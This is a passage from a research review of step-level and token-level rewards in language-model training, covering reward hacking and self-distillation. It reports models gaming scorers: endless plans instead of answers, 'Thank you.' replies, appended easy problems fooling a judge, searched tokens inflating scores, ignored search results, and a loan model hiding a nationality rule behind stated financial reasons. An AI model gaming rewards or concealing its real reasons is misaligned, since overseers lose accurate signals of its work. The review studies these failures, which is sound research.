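The solution failed, but summing the step scores gives its planning steps large positive credit. Step 4 was sound but gets negative credit because of the errors after it. The next update therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. If the model had stopped after step 3, its scores would have totaled 2.71, more than the 2.54 it got for attempting the problem. Each further planning step would have added almost a point.

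The model soon stopped solving problems. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven headed steps recommending various identities. The last step was to add the results and arrive at the final value, but the model never did this. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 39.5% before training to around 30% by training step 80. Cheng and colleagues date the collapse to training step 25.

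The scorer was roughly right about each step, since the plans were sensible. The problem came from adding up the step scores, which rewarded the model for every sound sentence it wrote. Rewarding only the change in the chance of success, as with potential-based bonuses, would have given little reward for a plan that led nowhere. The endless plans are reward hacking rather than a ritual learned from chance pairings with reward, because a model that stopped writing them would have lost reward.

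### Marking a solution by its worst step

A proof with one false step is a failed proof, however good the other steps are. Developers who use a scorer to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest mark for this reason. Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to training. If r_t is the mark for step t of n and w is the step with the lowest mark, then the credit for step t is

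$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the penalty because they led to it, while steps after it get none because they cannot change the result. In practice, the program multiplies each mark by a weight that grows steeply as the mark falls, then sums the weighted marks as usual. With the setting used for training, the first five steps in the table would get about −0.66, the next two −0.58 and the last two −0.01.

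Under this rule, ten planning steps earn no more than one. Training stayed stable for the first 200 training steps, and the model reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps needed with whole-answer reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% over the five tests with step scores alone and 48.3% with whole-answer reward alone.

Combining step scores with whole-answer reward gave the best average, 53.3%. The program scored steps on all 8,000 or so problems but checked the final answer on only about 800. Most of the improvement comes from AMC23, a small test where the combination scored 82.5% and each method alone scored 60%. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0% for the combination, 45.4% for step scores and 45.3% for whole-answer reward. In two other Qwen models, the combination beat step scores alone by 2 and 3 points.

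The checked answers had a clearer effect on stability. With step scores alone, hacking returned at around training step 270, with scores rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only step scores. The hacking hardly affects their accuracy figures because they report the best saved version of each model. The run with 10% checked answers remained about as stable as one that used whole-answer reward throughout.

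Simple arithmetic may explain why so few checks could be enough. Suppose an empty reply gets a mark of 0.95 and the worst step of a correct solution gets 0.90, so skipping the work gains 0.05. Suppose also that a tenth of problems give an extra point for a correct answer, and that the model has no way to distinguish them from the rest. Solving a problem then earns an extra 0.1 on average, which is more than skipping the work gains. When the marks for each step are summed, padding can gain several points, and checking 10% of answers is too little. This fits the experiments, in which the version that summed its marks collapsed at training step 25 even with the checked answers.

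### One enormous step and "Thank you."

Two other failures also ended in solutions with hardly any steps, but for different reasons. In one, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step by leaving out the blank lines that the program used to separate steps. One such solution works through the coordinates of a triangle, a midpoint and a distance without a blank line, and gives the final length as √545 when the correct answer is 30.

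Cheng and colleagues traced this to the baseline. They had subtracted the average step score in the model's other answers to the question from each step's score. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each total 0.6, a three-step answer loses 0.3 and ends up at +0.3, while a nine-step answer loses 0.9 and ends up at −0.3. A baseline normally cancels out because it does not depend on what the model writes next, but here the total subtracted grew with the number of steps, which the model controlled. The habit could therefore have developed even with perfectly accurate marks. The researchers avoided it by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

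The other failure came from the scorer. The model replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and received high scores. The scorer reads from left to right and scores each step based on the question and the steps before it. It cannot detect that nothing will follow, and "Thank you." contains no mathematical error. This failure eventually appeared in every run that used step scores alone.

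Scoring each solution by its worst step removed the reward for long plans, but it left, and probably strengthened, a smaller reward for saying very little. An additional step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so one unobjectionable sentence scores higher than a full solution with a single doubtful step.

Another kind of collapse is closer to chance pairing. Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards in a run that also checked answers. Until training step 360, only wrong answers were highly repetitive. At step 361, the checker accepted some long, repetitive answers that reached the right result. Within five updates, the model was repeating itself endlessly, and its accuracy and rewards had fallen sharply.

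Repetition had nothing to do with those answers being correct, and once it spread, it lowered the model's reward. However, the step scorer did not penalise repetition, so the doubled step rewards may have encouraged it. When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding repetitive solutions for correct answers, the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that their detector missed, which looks more like a response to the scoring than an accident.

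### Opposite rules, opposite habits

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward formulas and a judge that wrote out its reasons before marking each step. In one formula, 60% of the reward came from the judge's verdict on the whole answer and 40% from the fraction of steps it marked correct. Suppose a solution fails because one of its five steps is wrong. The fraction is 0.8, which adds 0.32 to the reward. If the model spreads the same working over 20 steps and still gets only one wrong, the fraction is 0.95, which adds 0.38. During training, the model split its working into smaller and smaller steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, when it broke simple additions into intermediate sums.

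Another formula divided each step's mark by the number of steps and gave each step credit for the later ones too. Before normalisation, each step in a correct ten-step solution earns 0.1. Tokens in the first step get credit for all ten steps, a total of 1, while tokens in the last step get only 0.1. If the model puts the same text into one step, every token gets 1. With this formula, the model put entire solutions into a single step.

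Both cases used the same starting model and judge, and only the formula changed. If a habit had arisen by accident, or the model had already tended towards it, there would be no reason to expect it to reverse with the formula. Each formula rewarded the habit that appeared under it, and the one-step solutions in *Stop Summation* have a similar explanation.

The judge's weaknesses led to a third habit. When Rahman and colleagues set no rules about format, the model attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The judge marked the appended problem and gave full reward, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. These runs gave one reward for the whole answer, so a model can exploit a learned judge without receiving any dense reward. The same habit appeared with a judge that did not mark solution steps, but after about 400 training steps instead of 50 to 100. Rahman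 and colleagues stopped the habit by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

### Critics that repeated themselves

Step scores have also produced repetition in a task with no mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two replies to a user, write a critique and name the better reply. Checking only the final choice is a poor test of the critique, because a guess is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for one smaller model. Whole-answer reward would have reinforced the flawed critiques along with the good ones.

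The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. At first, they measured the share of the human's points that the model had found. If the human made four points, a critique with four points, two of them matching, would score 50%, while a critique with 20 points that included all four would score 100%. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, and its results on standard tests got worse.

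They then switched to F1, a measure that also accounts for unmatched points. It gives the short critique 50% and the long one 33%. This worked for a while, but with longer training the model began repeating the same criticism. Its critique score kept rising while its choices got worse. Perhaps the language model that compared the critiques was counting each repetition as another match. The researchers then instructed that comparison model to check for repeated arguments first.

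Both habits came from scorer bias. The model repeated points in its critiques because repetition raised the score, though this looks like the most ritualistic behaviour among these cases. The program combined the marks for the choice and the critique into one reward for the whole answer, so the repetition did not depend on crediting each sentence separately.

### Whether step scorers respond to style or logic

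*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested what publicly available step scorers respond to, using mainly one from Qwen and others from the Skywork family. Rewording, padding or shortening a solution changed its average mark by no more than 0.04. Changes that broke the logic had less consistent effects. Altering the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted it lowered the average mark by 0.85 with the Qwen scorer and 0.45 with Skywork's. Deleting the question altogether lowered the marks by only 0.07 and 0.20, so the scorers gave a solution a similar mark whether or not the question was included.

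Some of the details are less reliable. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's scorer detects when a solution belongs to a different question and that Qwen's mostly does not, but their averages show a larger drop in score for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

They then used a computer search to find 100 tokens that would raise the marks of flawed solutions. With the smallest Skywork scorer, the average mark for eight solutions rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens raised the average for eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting. A larger Skywork scorer was much less vulnerable, and the search failed against the Qwen scorer.

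Ordinary training exposed weaknesses in both scorers. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model with GRPO on difficult competition problems, using the step scorer's marks as the only reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the model produced elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To measure how much of this gain came from wording, the researchers had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions had scored 0.246, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The remaining 57% doesn't show better reasoning either, since hardly any of the trained model's answers were correct.

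Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed their scores, but rewording the trained model's solutions lowered their scores by 0.17. Training had evidently led the model to use phrasings that raise the score and rarely occur in ordinary solutions. A developer who tests a scorer only on existing text could wrongly conclude that style doesn't affect its scores.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The model's entire reply to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The scorer checks for the first wrong step, and this sentence contains none. As in the "Thank you." runs, the program rated each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The phrase was the safest way to get full marks, though someone who saw only the finished model might mistake it for a superstition.

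Training was likely to fail in this experiment because a small model working on hard problems writes few correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment still shows what step scores reward when nothing else checks the answer.

### Searches whose results made no difference

Research agents answer questions by searching the web and other sources. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training can leave these agents making searches that look useful but have no influence on what they write next. When the researchers replaced an agent's search results with the single word "content", the agent wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. Ma and colleagues print only one example but say the pattern was consistent.

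This agent's reward combined the correctness of its final answer with a check on the format of its tool calls and other markup. It had never received step scores. When Ma and colleagues trained it with more tools to choose from, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens and reads a page.

They offer two explanations, which correspond to different routes. The agent may have been rewarded for making a call whether or not it used the result, which would be scorer bias. Or a tool that happened to bring reward early in training may have been used more and so collected more reward, while the alternatives fell out of use. Which tool dominates could then depend on chance, as it does for the movements in the small model of the turning pigeon. But web search was also useful for these questions, so it could have dominated because it worked. Training several agents from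 the same starting point would help show whether luck was involved.

Checking the steps more closely reduced the habit. Ma and colleagues required the agent to state after every search whether the results had helped and to cite the ones it used. A program checked that the citations existed. It also replaced the cited text with something irrelevant at one random step in each run, and rewarded the agent if its confidence in the result fell. The reward therefore included something close to a removal test. The trained agent recognised the blanked results as useless and tried another tool.

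The new agent also did better on biomedical questions with a search tool it had never used. On one set, adding an irrelevant tool lowered its score from 45.6% to 43.9%, while the score of an agent trained in the old way fell from 38.9% to 31.8%. Part of the difference may come from the GPT-5 example runs that the new agent imitated first, although imitation alone gave poor results on other questions. The program averaged all the checks into one score for the run, so these results support inspecting steps but not crediting them separately.

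### Where step scores helped

*ScalePRM* also got good results with a judge that marked every step but gave a single reward, based on its final verdict and shared by all tokens. This averaged 47.4% over six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for training on the correct answers. As a control, Rahman and colleagues rewarded answers at random, and accuracy stayed flat. The gain therefore came from the judge's verdicts and not from the kind of drift that might explain some of the coin-toss results.

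They also tried a formula that keeps the whole-answer advantage for correct steps in successful solutions and for incorrect steps in failed ones, and sets it to zero for all other steps. On three of the tests, this formula scored 44.0%, the best of any they tried, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, solutions grew so long that the judge missed most errors, so the formula withheld little credit.

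Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) made the most direct comparison in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, which took the untrained model 15 to 87 turns depending on the task. One version received only a score for the finished work. Two others also received a score for every turn from a language-model judge, and the training program compared each score with those for the same turn in the model's other attempts. In one of these two versions, the turn scores kept the same weight throughout the 50 updates. In the other, their weight fell gradually to zero between updates 20 and 30.

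| Reward | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off unfinished | Turns with a self-correction phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% | 17.7% |
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 19.0% |
| With turn scores throughout | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 24.8% |
| With turn scores that faded out | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 36.0% |

Turn scores encouraged the model to look at more frames and reason at greater length, both sensible behaviors. But when the weight on these scores stayed constant, the model kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or time in nearly half of its attempts. Its turn scores kept rising while the quality of its finished work fell. Fading out the turn scores avoided most of these problems and gave the best overall result.

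The benefit was largest on the longest task, which covers sound and transitions. The score on that task was 0.293 with fading turn scores and 0.201 without any. On the three shorter tasks, turn scores added little or nothing. Zhao and colleagues had the judge rate the untrained model's turns and found that attempts at the longest task mixed good and bad turns far more than attempts at the others, which is when a shared score is least informative.

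The last column of the table counts turns in which the model announces that it is correcting itself, whether or not the correction is valid. This is the measure closest to the phrasing habits at issue. The phrases may be a by-product of real checking, or the judge may have given turns higher scores just for containing them. Zhao and colleagues did not try removing the phrases. In one version, the turn scores were faded out and had no influence after update 30, but the model still ended up using these phrases about twice as often as the version trained only on finished work. Another 20 updates of rewarding only the result had not brought their use back down. Similarly, the pigeons that had learned to visit an invisible sphere kept going there after the visits stopped earning food.

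## Token scores from a model that has seen the answer

Step scorers require a second model and labelled solutions to train it on. Self-distillation avoids both by giving a copy of the model the solution and having it score every token the original wrote without the solution. These scores can favour stock phrases as much as useful steps. However, only a few researchers have counted phrases in the trained models' output, and they found that some became more common and others rarer.

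### Scoring the same text twice

The student, the model in training, writes an answer from the problem alone. The training program then passes that answer through the copy, or teacher, whose prompt also contains the solution, the correct final answer, or an error message. The teacher only supplies a second probability for each token, in addition to the student's.

As with any teacher that scores tokens, the reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

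$$r_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_T is the teacher, π_θ is the student, x is the problem and z is the solution.

Suppose the problem is to find the price of an 80-dollar coat at 15% off. The solution begins "To find the sale price, multiply 80 by 0.85". The student writes "To get the price, multiply 80 by 0.15", which gives the discount instead. If we treat 0.15 as one token and use invented probabilities, three of the student's tokens might score as follows.

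| Token | Probability without the solution | Probability with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| "multiply" | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 |
| "0.15" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |

The large penalty falls exactly where the mistake occurs, whereas a single reward for the whole answer cannot locate the mistake. But "To" gets as much reward as "multiply", only because the solution starts with the same word.

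A positive score does not make a phrase more common without limit. Suppose that the student would use a phrase at some point with probability p and the teacher with probability q. If the student writes the phrase, it scores ln(q/p). If the student writes something else, that scores ln((1−q)/(1−p)). The average push on the phrase's log-odds is then

$$p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

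The push is positive while the student uses the phrase less than the teacher would, and negative once the student uses it more. When the two match, the push is zero and so is every individual score, so the phrase doesn't drift at random as it did with the coin tosses. The loss functions used in practice differ in detail, but they also aim to match the student to the teacher. Self-distillation from a teacher that never changes should therefore not build up new habits by chance pairing, but it should pass on the teacher's habits, including any the teacher has only because the solution is in its prompt.

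### Filler that scored as well as the algorithm

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Bayes' rule to show, in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, that a token's score is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the solution text, given the problem and the answer so far. This assumes that the model's predictions with and without the solution are consistent with each other. In the coat example, writing "To" doubles the probability of that particular solution, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. A token can therefore receive credit for matching the solution's style as well as for making progress on the problem.

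If the teacher's only extra information is whether the answer passed, each token's score is the change in the log probability of success, which is a potential-based reward. But self-distillation usually credits each token with only its own score, so it lacks the protection that such rewards offer when credit includes all later scores.

Shen and colleagues use a model's answer to a coding question about binary strings to illustrate the problem. Generic tokens such as "import", and filler such as "To solve this problem efficiently", scored about as highly as the choice of algorithm. They use the term "input-generic component" for the part of the score that would be much the same for any question.

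To separate it out, they keep the answer and the solution but replace the problem with an unrelated one. If the teacher still finds a token likely, the token has little to do with the original problem. Their method, CREDIT, subtracts a fraction λ of the log-probability that the teacher gives the token under the unrelated problem x′:

$$R_t = r_t - \lambda \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x', z, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that, given a geometry problem instead of the coat problem, the teacher would still give "To" a probability of 0.5 but would give "multiply" only 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the score of "To" rises from 0.69 to 0.76 and that of "multiply" from 0.69 to 1.08. Both rise because the logarithm being subtracted is never positive. But an amount added to every candidate token at the same position cancels out, so the score of "To" falls relative to that of any less generic opening.

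In the binary-string example, subtracting the whole generic component removed most of the credit for filler. Problem-specific words such as "swap" and "contiguous" kept positive scores, and "median", from a wrong approach, got a negative score. But in the main training runs, CREDIT subtracted only a tenth of that component, so much of the credit for filler must have remained. Subtracting larger fractions lowered accuracy. At λ = 0.5, the problem-specific part of the scores shrank from about 0.18 to 0.07 during training.

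The table gives average accuracy on four science subjects and a tool-use test, using the best result each method reached during training.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 30.4% |
| Whole-answer reward (GRPO) | 58.4% | 54.6% |
| Self-distillation | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Self-distillation with CREDIT | 67.0% | 68.2% |

Most of the improvement over whole-answer reward comes from self-distillation itself. More than half of CREDIT's further gain with OLMo comes from biology, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. On a coding benchmark, CREDIT raised Qwen's accuracy from 48.1% to 49.8% and added about 1% to training time.

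Shen and colleagues report accuracy and answer length but no count of filler phrases, so their results do not show whether CREDIT made the model write less filler. Answers to the coding problems more than doubled in length during training with whole-answer reward. Both forms of self-distillation kept answers shorter than that, even though the uncorrected form had scored filler highly. High scores for filler evidently do not always lead to padded answers.

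### Scores unrelated to correctness

Good token scores should at least be higher on average in correct answers than in wrong ones. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. For each answer, another language model wrote one helpful explanation and one that was plausible but wrong. A token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the wrong one.

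Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores over each answer and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.505, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A language-model judge with the same information picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time. The explanations were therefore informative, but the token probabilities did not reflect that information.

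Training with whole-answer reward alone reached 64.2% on the competition. Each of five ways of adding the token scores lowered this, to between 24.2% and 33.9%. Some versions limited the size of the scores or gave them less weight where the model was already confident, but neither change was enough to match whole-answer reward alone. The competition has only 30 questions, but the smallest of the five differences was 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18 to 43.

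The scores may have reflected how the explanations were worded. The helpful explanations left out some numbers so that the student could not just copy them, and often included formatting advice. The wrong ones stated their numbers outright. Models trained on the token scores gave complete, boxed final answers more often than the model trained on whole-answer reward, but far fewer of those answers were right. The models may have picked up this habit from the formatting advice, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test that.

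According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, the earlier paper *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne et al., 2026) found that much of the teacher's supervision fell on punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"). The teacher also followed the reference solution more closely than correctness, and its average loss per token was the same for right and wrong answers. These findings describe the scores, and scoring a token doesn't by itself make a model write it more often.

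Scores can also be concentrated on a few tokens. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' analyses, the 10% of tokens where the model was least certain received 57% to 71% of the total adjustment. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, found that 3.08% of tokens accounted for 51.78% of the total gap between teacher and student. The binary-string example, where scores were nearly uniform, may therefore not be typical. Uncertain positions include choices between equally good wordings as well as choices between approaches.

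Results were much better on biology questions. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these with a teacher that saw only a sentence stating the correct answer. When the student answered directly, the AUC was 0.924 and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. When it reasoned first, the AUC was 0.813 and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. Shen and colleagues also found that token scores did better in biology, with 51.8% for ordinary self-distillation and 29.4% for whole-answer reward.

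Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AUC before training. This is a sensible check, but the comparison covers two systems that also differ in model, subject and type of score, so it cannot establish how well the AUC predicts success. A high AUC can also be easy to get when the teacher knows the final answer, because the teacher then gives a wrong final answer a very low probability. That can separate right from wrong answers even if the scores on all the earlier words are uninformative. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* that self-distillation gives inconsistent gains in mathematics even when it works elsewhere.

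### Solutions borrowed from other problems

The usual explanation for the gains is that the teacher knows the solution to the problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* by giving the teacher a solved example from a different problem. They stated in the prompt that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on three competitions after training with various teachers.

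| What the teacher saw besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| The problem's own solution | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| The same algebra example every time | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| That example with an error in it | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
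| A trivial example, 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Showing the teacher one algebra example with a wrong answer worked at least as well as showing it the correct solution to each problem. The example cannot have given the teacher information about which of the student's steps were right. It must have changed the style of solution the teacher predicted, and the student learned some of that style. Accuracy improved, so the style as a whole was not a ritual, though it could have included useless phrases alongside the useful parts.

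Models trained with other contexts learned bad habits. With the 1 + 1 example, the trained model's answers averaged 19,029 tokens, compared with 6,428 for the correct algebra example. With physics examples, many answers became repetitive and never ended. These habits presumably came from the teacher, so they are closer to scorer bias than to chance pairing. But Ichihara and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so chance could account for some of the differences.

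The last row is the strangest because accuracy fell almost to zero. By the formula above, a teacher with the same information as the student should give every token a score near zero and teach the student nothing. Small differences in the wording of the two prompts might have started the decline, and the loss function might then have made it worse. Ichihara and colleagues used a clipped loss, and *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) describes the standard version, in which no candidate token can add more than 0.05 to the loss. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 50%. Once the student's probability falls below about 45%, the token reaches that limit and the loss stops pushing its probability back up. A small accidental shift could then grow instead of being corrected.

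The correct solution still helps a teacher that has to write an answer itself. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested a model on problems it had failed in all 12 attempts. Showing it the solution raised its accuracy substantially, while showing it the solution to another problem hardly helped. A third of the improved answers closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half were self-contained.

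Du and colleagues found that the teacher's improvement from seeing the solution did not carry over to the student. With the solution in view, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 95.9% of a set of competition problems in at least one of eight attempts, up from 76.4% without it. But after training on that teacher's scores, the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66% to 56%. Solving a problem with the solution in view is evidently a different skill from judging which words will help a student that can't see it.

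### Phrases left over from the teacher's prompt

The clearest examples of useless phrases in trained models are ones that make sense only with the teacher's prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) trained models with a teacher whose prompt included a worked example or a passage of text. Such a teacher tends to begin with phrases like "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...". The trained students sometimes began the same way when their own prompts had no text or example.

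These phrases nearly meet the full definition of a ritual. Training introduced them, and nobody wanted them. The researchers suppressed them by ignoring the scores on the first few tokens of each answer, which did not reduce accuracy. The cause was scorer bias. The scorer had a text, so it favored openings like "Based on the text", which make no sense from a model without one. The researchers consider the fix makeshift. It can remove stock openings, but it doesn't change the scores on phrases later in the answer.

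Du and colleagues saw the same thing in mathematics. Their student models referred to "the given solution" when tested with only the question. Neither paper reports how often these phrases appeared, so they could have been in one answer in ten or one in a thousand.

Du and colleagues looked at tokens on which teacher and student strongly disagreed to find out what the teacher was encouraging. The teacher had an outline of the solution's steps. The researchers kept the student's token and let the teacher continue from it for up to 15 more tokens. These continuations contained 507 explicit references to the private outline and only 64 recognisable signs of correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily". A high-scoring "But" may therefore lead to a correction or to a remark about the outline, which the student has never seen, and the score on "But" alone does not show which.

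The proposed remedy gives less weight to a disagreement when the student assigns the teacher's continuation a very high or very low probability. Of the least likely continuations, 91.35% contained leaked information. The method also shows the teacher only the part of the outline that the student has already reached and the next step. Combined with a change in the order of problems, these measures raised the average share of problems solved in eight attempts from 65.8% to 72.5%.

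### Teachers that copy their students

A frozen teacher limits how common a phrase can become. Many training programs remove that limit by updating the teacher with the student's latest parameters. Suppose the solution in the teacher's prompt always adds 0.7 to the log-odds of some phrase, and the student starts by using it 10% of the time. The teacher would then use it 18% of the time, and the student learns to match that rate. If the program copies the student into the teacher, the teacher's rate rises to 31%, and after the next copy it rises to 48%. A modest bias can therefore grow into a dominant habit without any chance pairing.

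In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report such a loop, in which teacher and student amplify each other's frequent artifacts. Training a model on mathematics with a frozen teacher raised its average score on five tests from 67.4% to 71.9%, but the average fell to 65.3% when the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at every step.

However, copying the student into the teacher completely every ten steps gave the best result, 72.9%. By the arithmetic above, complete copying should spread a biased phrase at least as far. Wang and colleagues think the damage comes from a target that changes at every step, because small fluctuations in the teacher then affect every token. Their accuracy figures don't measure whether the model trained with complete copies also picked up more stock phrases.

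Wang and colleagues also compared scoring only the final reply with scoring both the reasoning and the reply. Scoring the reasoning helped in tool use, where reasoning is short and follows a fixed format. It hurt in mathematics and science, where they say long reasoning often contains redundant self-checks and formatting habits that have little to do with the result. When they trained on four subjects in turn, the model trained by self-distillation with a frozen teacher lost much of what it had gained, falling from 56.4% to 34.4% in mathematics. The model trained with whole-answer reward learned less at first but finished above the original model in every category.

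### Making "wait" rarer or more common

Two studies counted particular words during or after training, and their results point in opposite directions. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned from token scores given by the larger Qwen3-8B, which scored with or without seeing the solution.

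| Qwen3-1.7B | "wait" per 1,000 tokens | "hmm" per 1,000 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.85 | 1.45 | 37.2% |
| Teacher without the solution | 3.79 | 1.68 | 39.2% |
| Teacher with the solution | 2.54 | 1.11 | 35.0% |

When the larger model was given only the problem, its scores barely changed how often the student used "wait". Adding the solution to the larger model's prompt cut the word's frequency by a third, so the drop came from the solution rather than from token scoring in general. The teacher was a different model from the student, so this was not strictly self-distillation. When each of five models learned from a copy of itself, the effect was smaller. Words for checking, such as "verify", fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while words for backtracking, including "wait", fell only from 6.45 to 6.29.

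The token scores explain the direction of the change. Text written by someone who can see the solution seldom needs to change course, so the teacher gives a low probability to words that signal a change of course. In one wrong answer, "But" and "wait" scored −1.96 and −4.97. In an answer that ended correctly, one "but" scored −12.70, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did.

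After training, all five models were 0.8 to 6.4 points less accurate when Kaur and colleagues let them write up to 38,912 tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as before or better. The loss is only weak evidence that the missing words were useful, because training also shortened the answers and changed much else. Whether "wait" helps models reason is a separate question. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues likewise found that a well-informed teacher suppresses expressions of uncertainty, and they attribute losses in mathematics to this suppression.

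*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) instead measured a rise in answer length and in the density of self-correction words as a teacher scored the text that its student was currently writing. Both eventually exceeded the teacher's level. The word list includes common words such as "but" and "no", so the increase reflects a hesitant style and may not mean that the student corrected itself more often. Even so, this is more direct evidence of a growing verbal habit than high scores for filler are.

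A student that only imitated its teacher should not have exceeded the teacher's rate of self-correction. This student may have done so because the teacher scored each word as a continuation of the student's text. A teacher that rarely writes "wait" in its own answers may still assign a high probability to another "wait" in a text that already contains several, which would reward the student for adding more. Having the teacher continue some of the student's half-finished answers would test this explanation. If it is right, the teacher should correct itself more often in those continuations than in answers it writes from the beginning.

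## Reasoning text that may do no work

Many language models write long reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. If this training also teaches models to write useless text, dense reward cannot be the only source of rituals. But it is hard to establish that text is useless, because text that does nothing can look just like text that helps in a way that isn't obvious.

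### Text that accompanied a correct answer

Caleb Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that much of this text is left over from training. Whole-answer reward credits every token of a successful answer, so training can preserve text that did not contribute to its success. Biddulph had expected reinforcement learning to trim a model's reasoning until every token was useful, but now compares the leftover text to vestigial organs, which remain after they have lost their use.

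Early in training, the text may be useful because a model that writes down the right consideration is more likely to give the right answer. Later, the model may learn to reach that answer in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, without writing the consideration down first. Answers then earn the same reward with or without it.

Suppose a model states the deciding consideration in 30% of its answers, and is right 90% of the time when it does and 50% when it doesn't. The average push on the log-odds of stating it is η × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4, by the same arithmetic as for the coin tosses, where 0.4 is the difference in accuracy. Once the model is also right 90% of the time without stating it, the difference is zero and so is the average push. The habit then stays at the frequency it has reached, apart from chance drift.

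A commenter on the post pointed out that harder problems may need several written steps. Biddulph expects some unnecessary text on those problems too. A model might be able to do five steps of a proof in one pass and still write out all five.

### Loan decisions by a hidden rule

In *Do models say what they learn* (2025), Andy Arditi and colleagues built a task simple enough to test this. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, descriptions of invented loan applicants, including their nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. In the main experiment, the correct recommendation was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The instructions did not mention this rule, and the rewards did not depend on what the reasoning said.

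The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason, but described the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. One applicant, a 65-year-old administrator, spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When the prompt listed him as Canadian, the model wrote that the deficit was "not significant enough to be a major concern" and approved the loan. It rejected the loan when he was listed as American, citing a relatively high risk of default.

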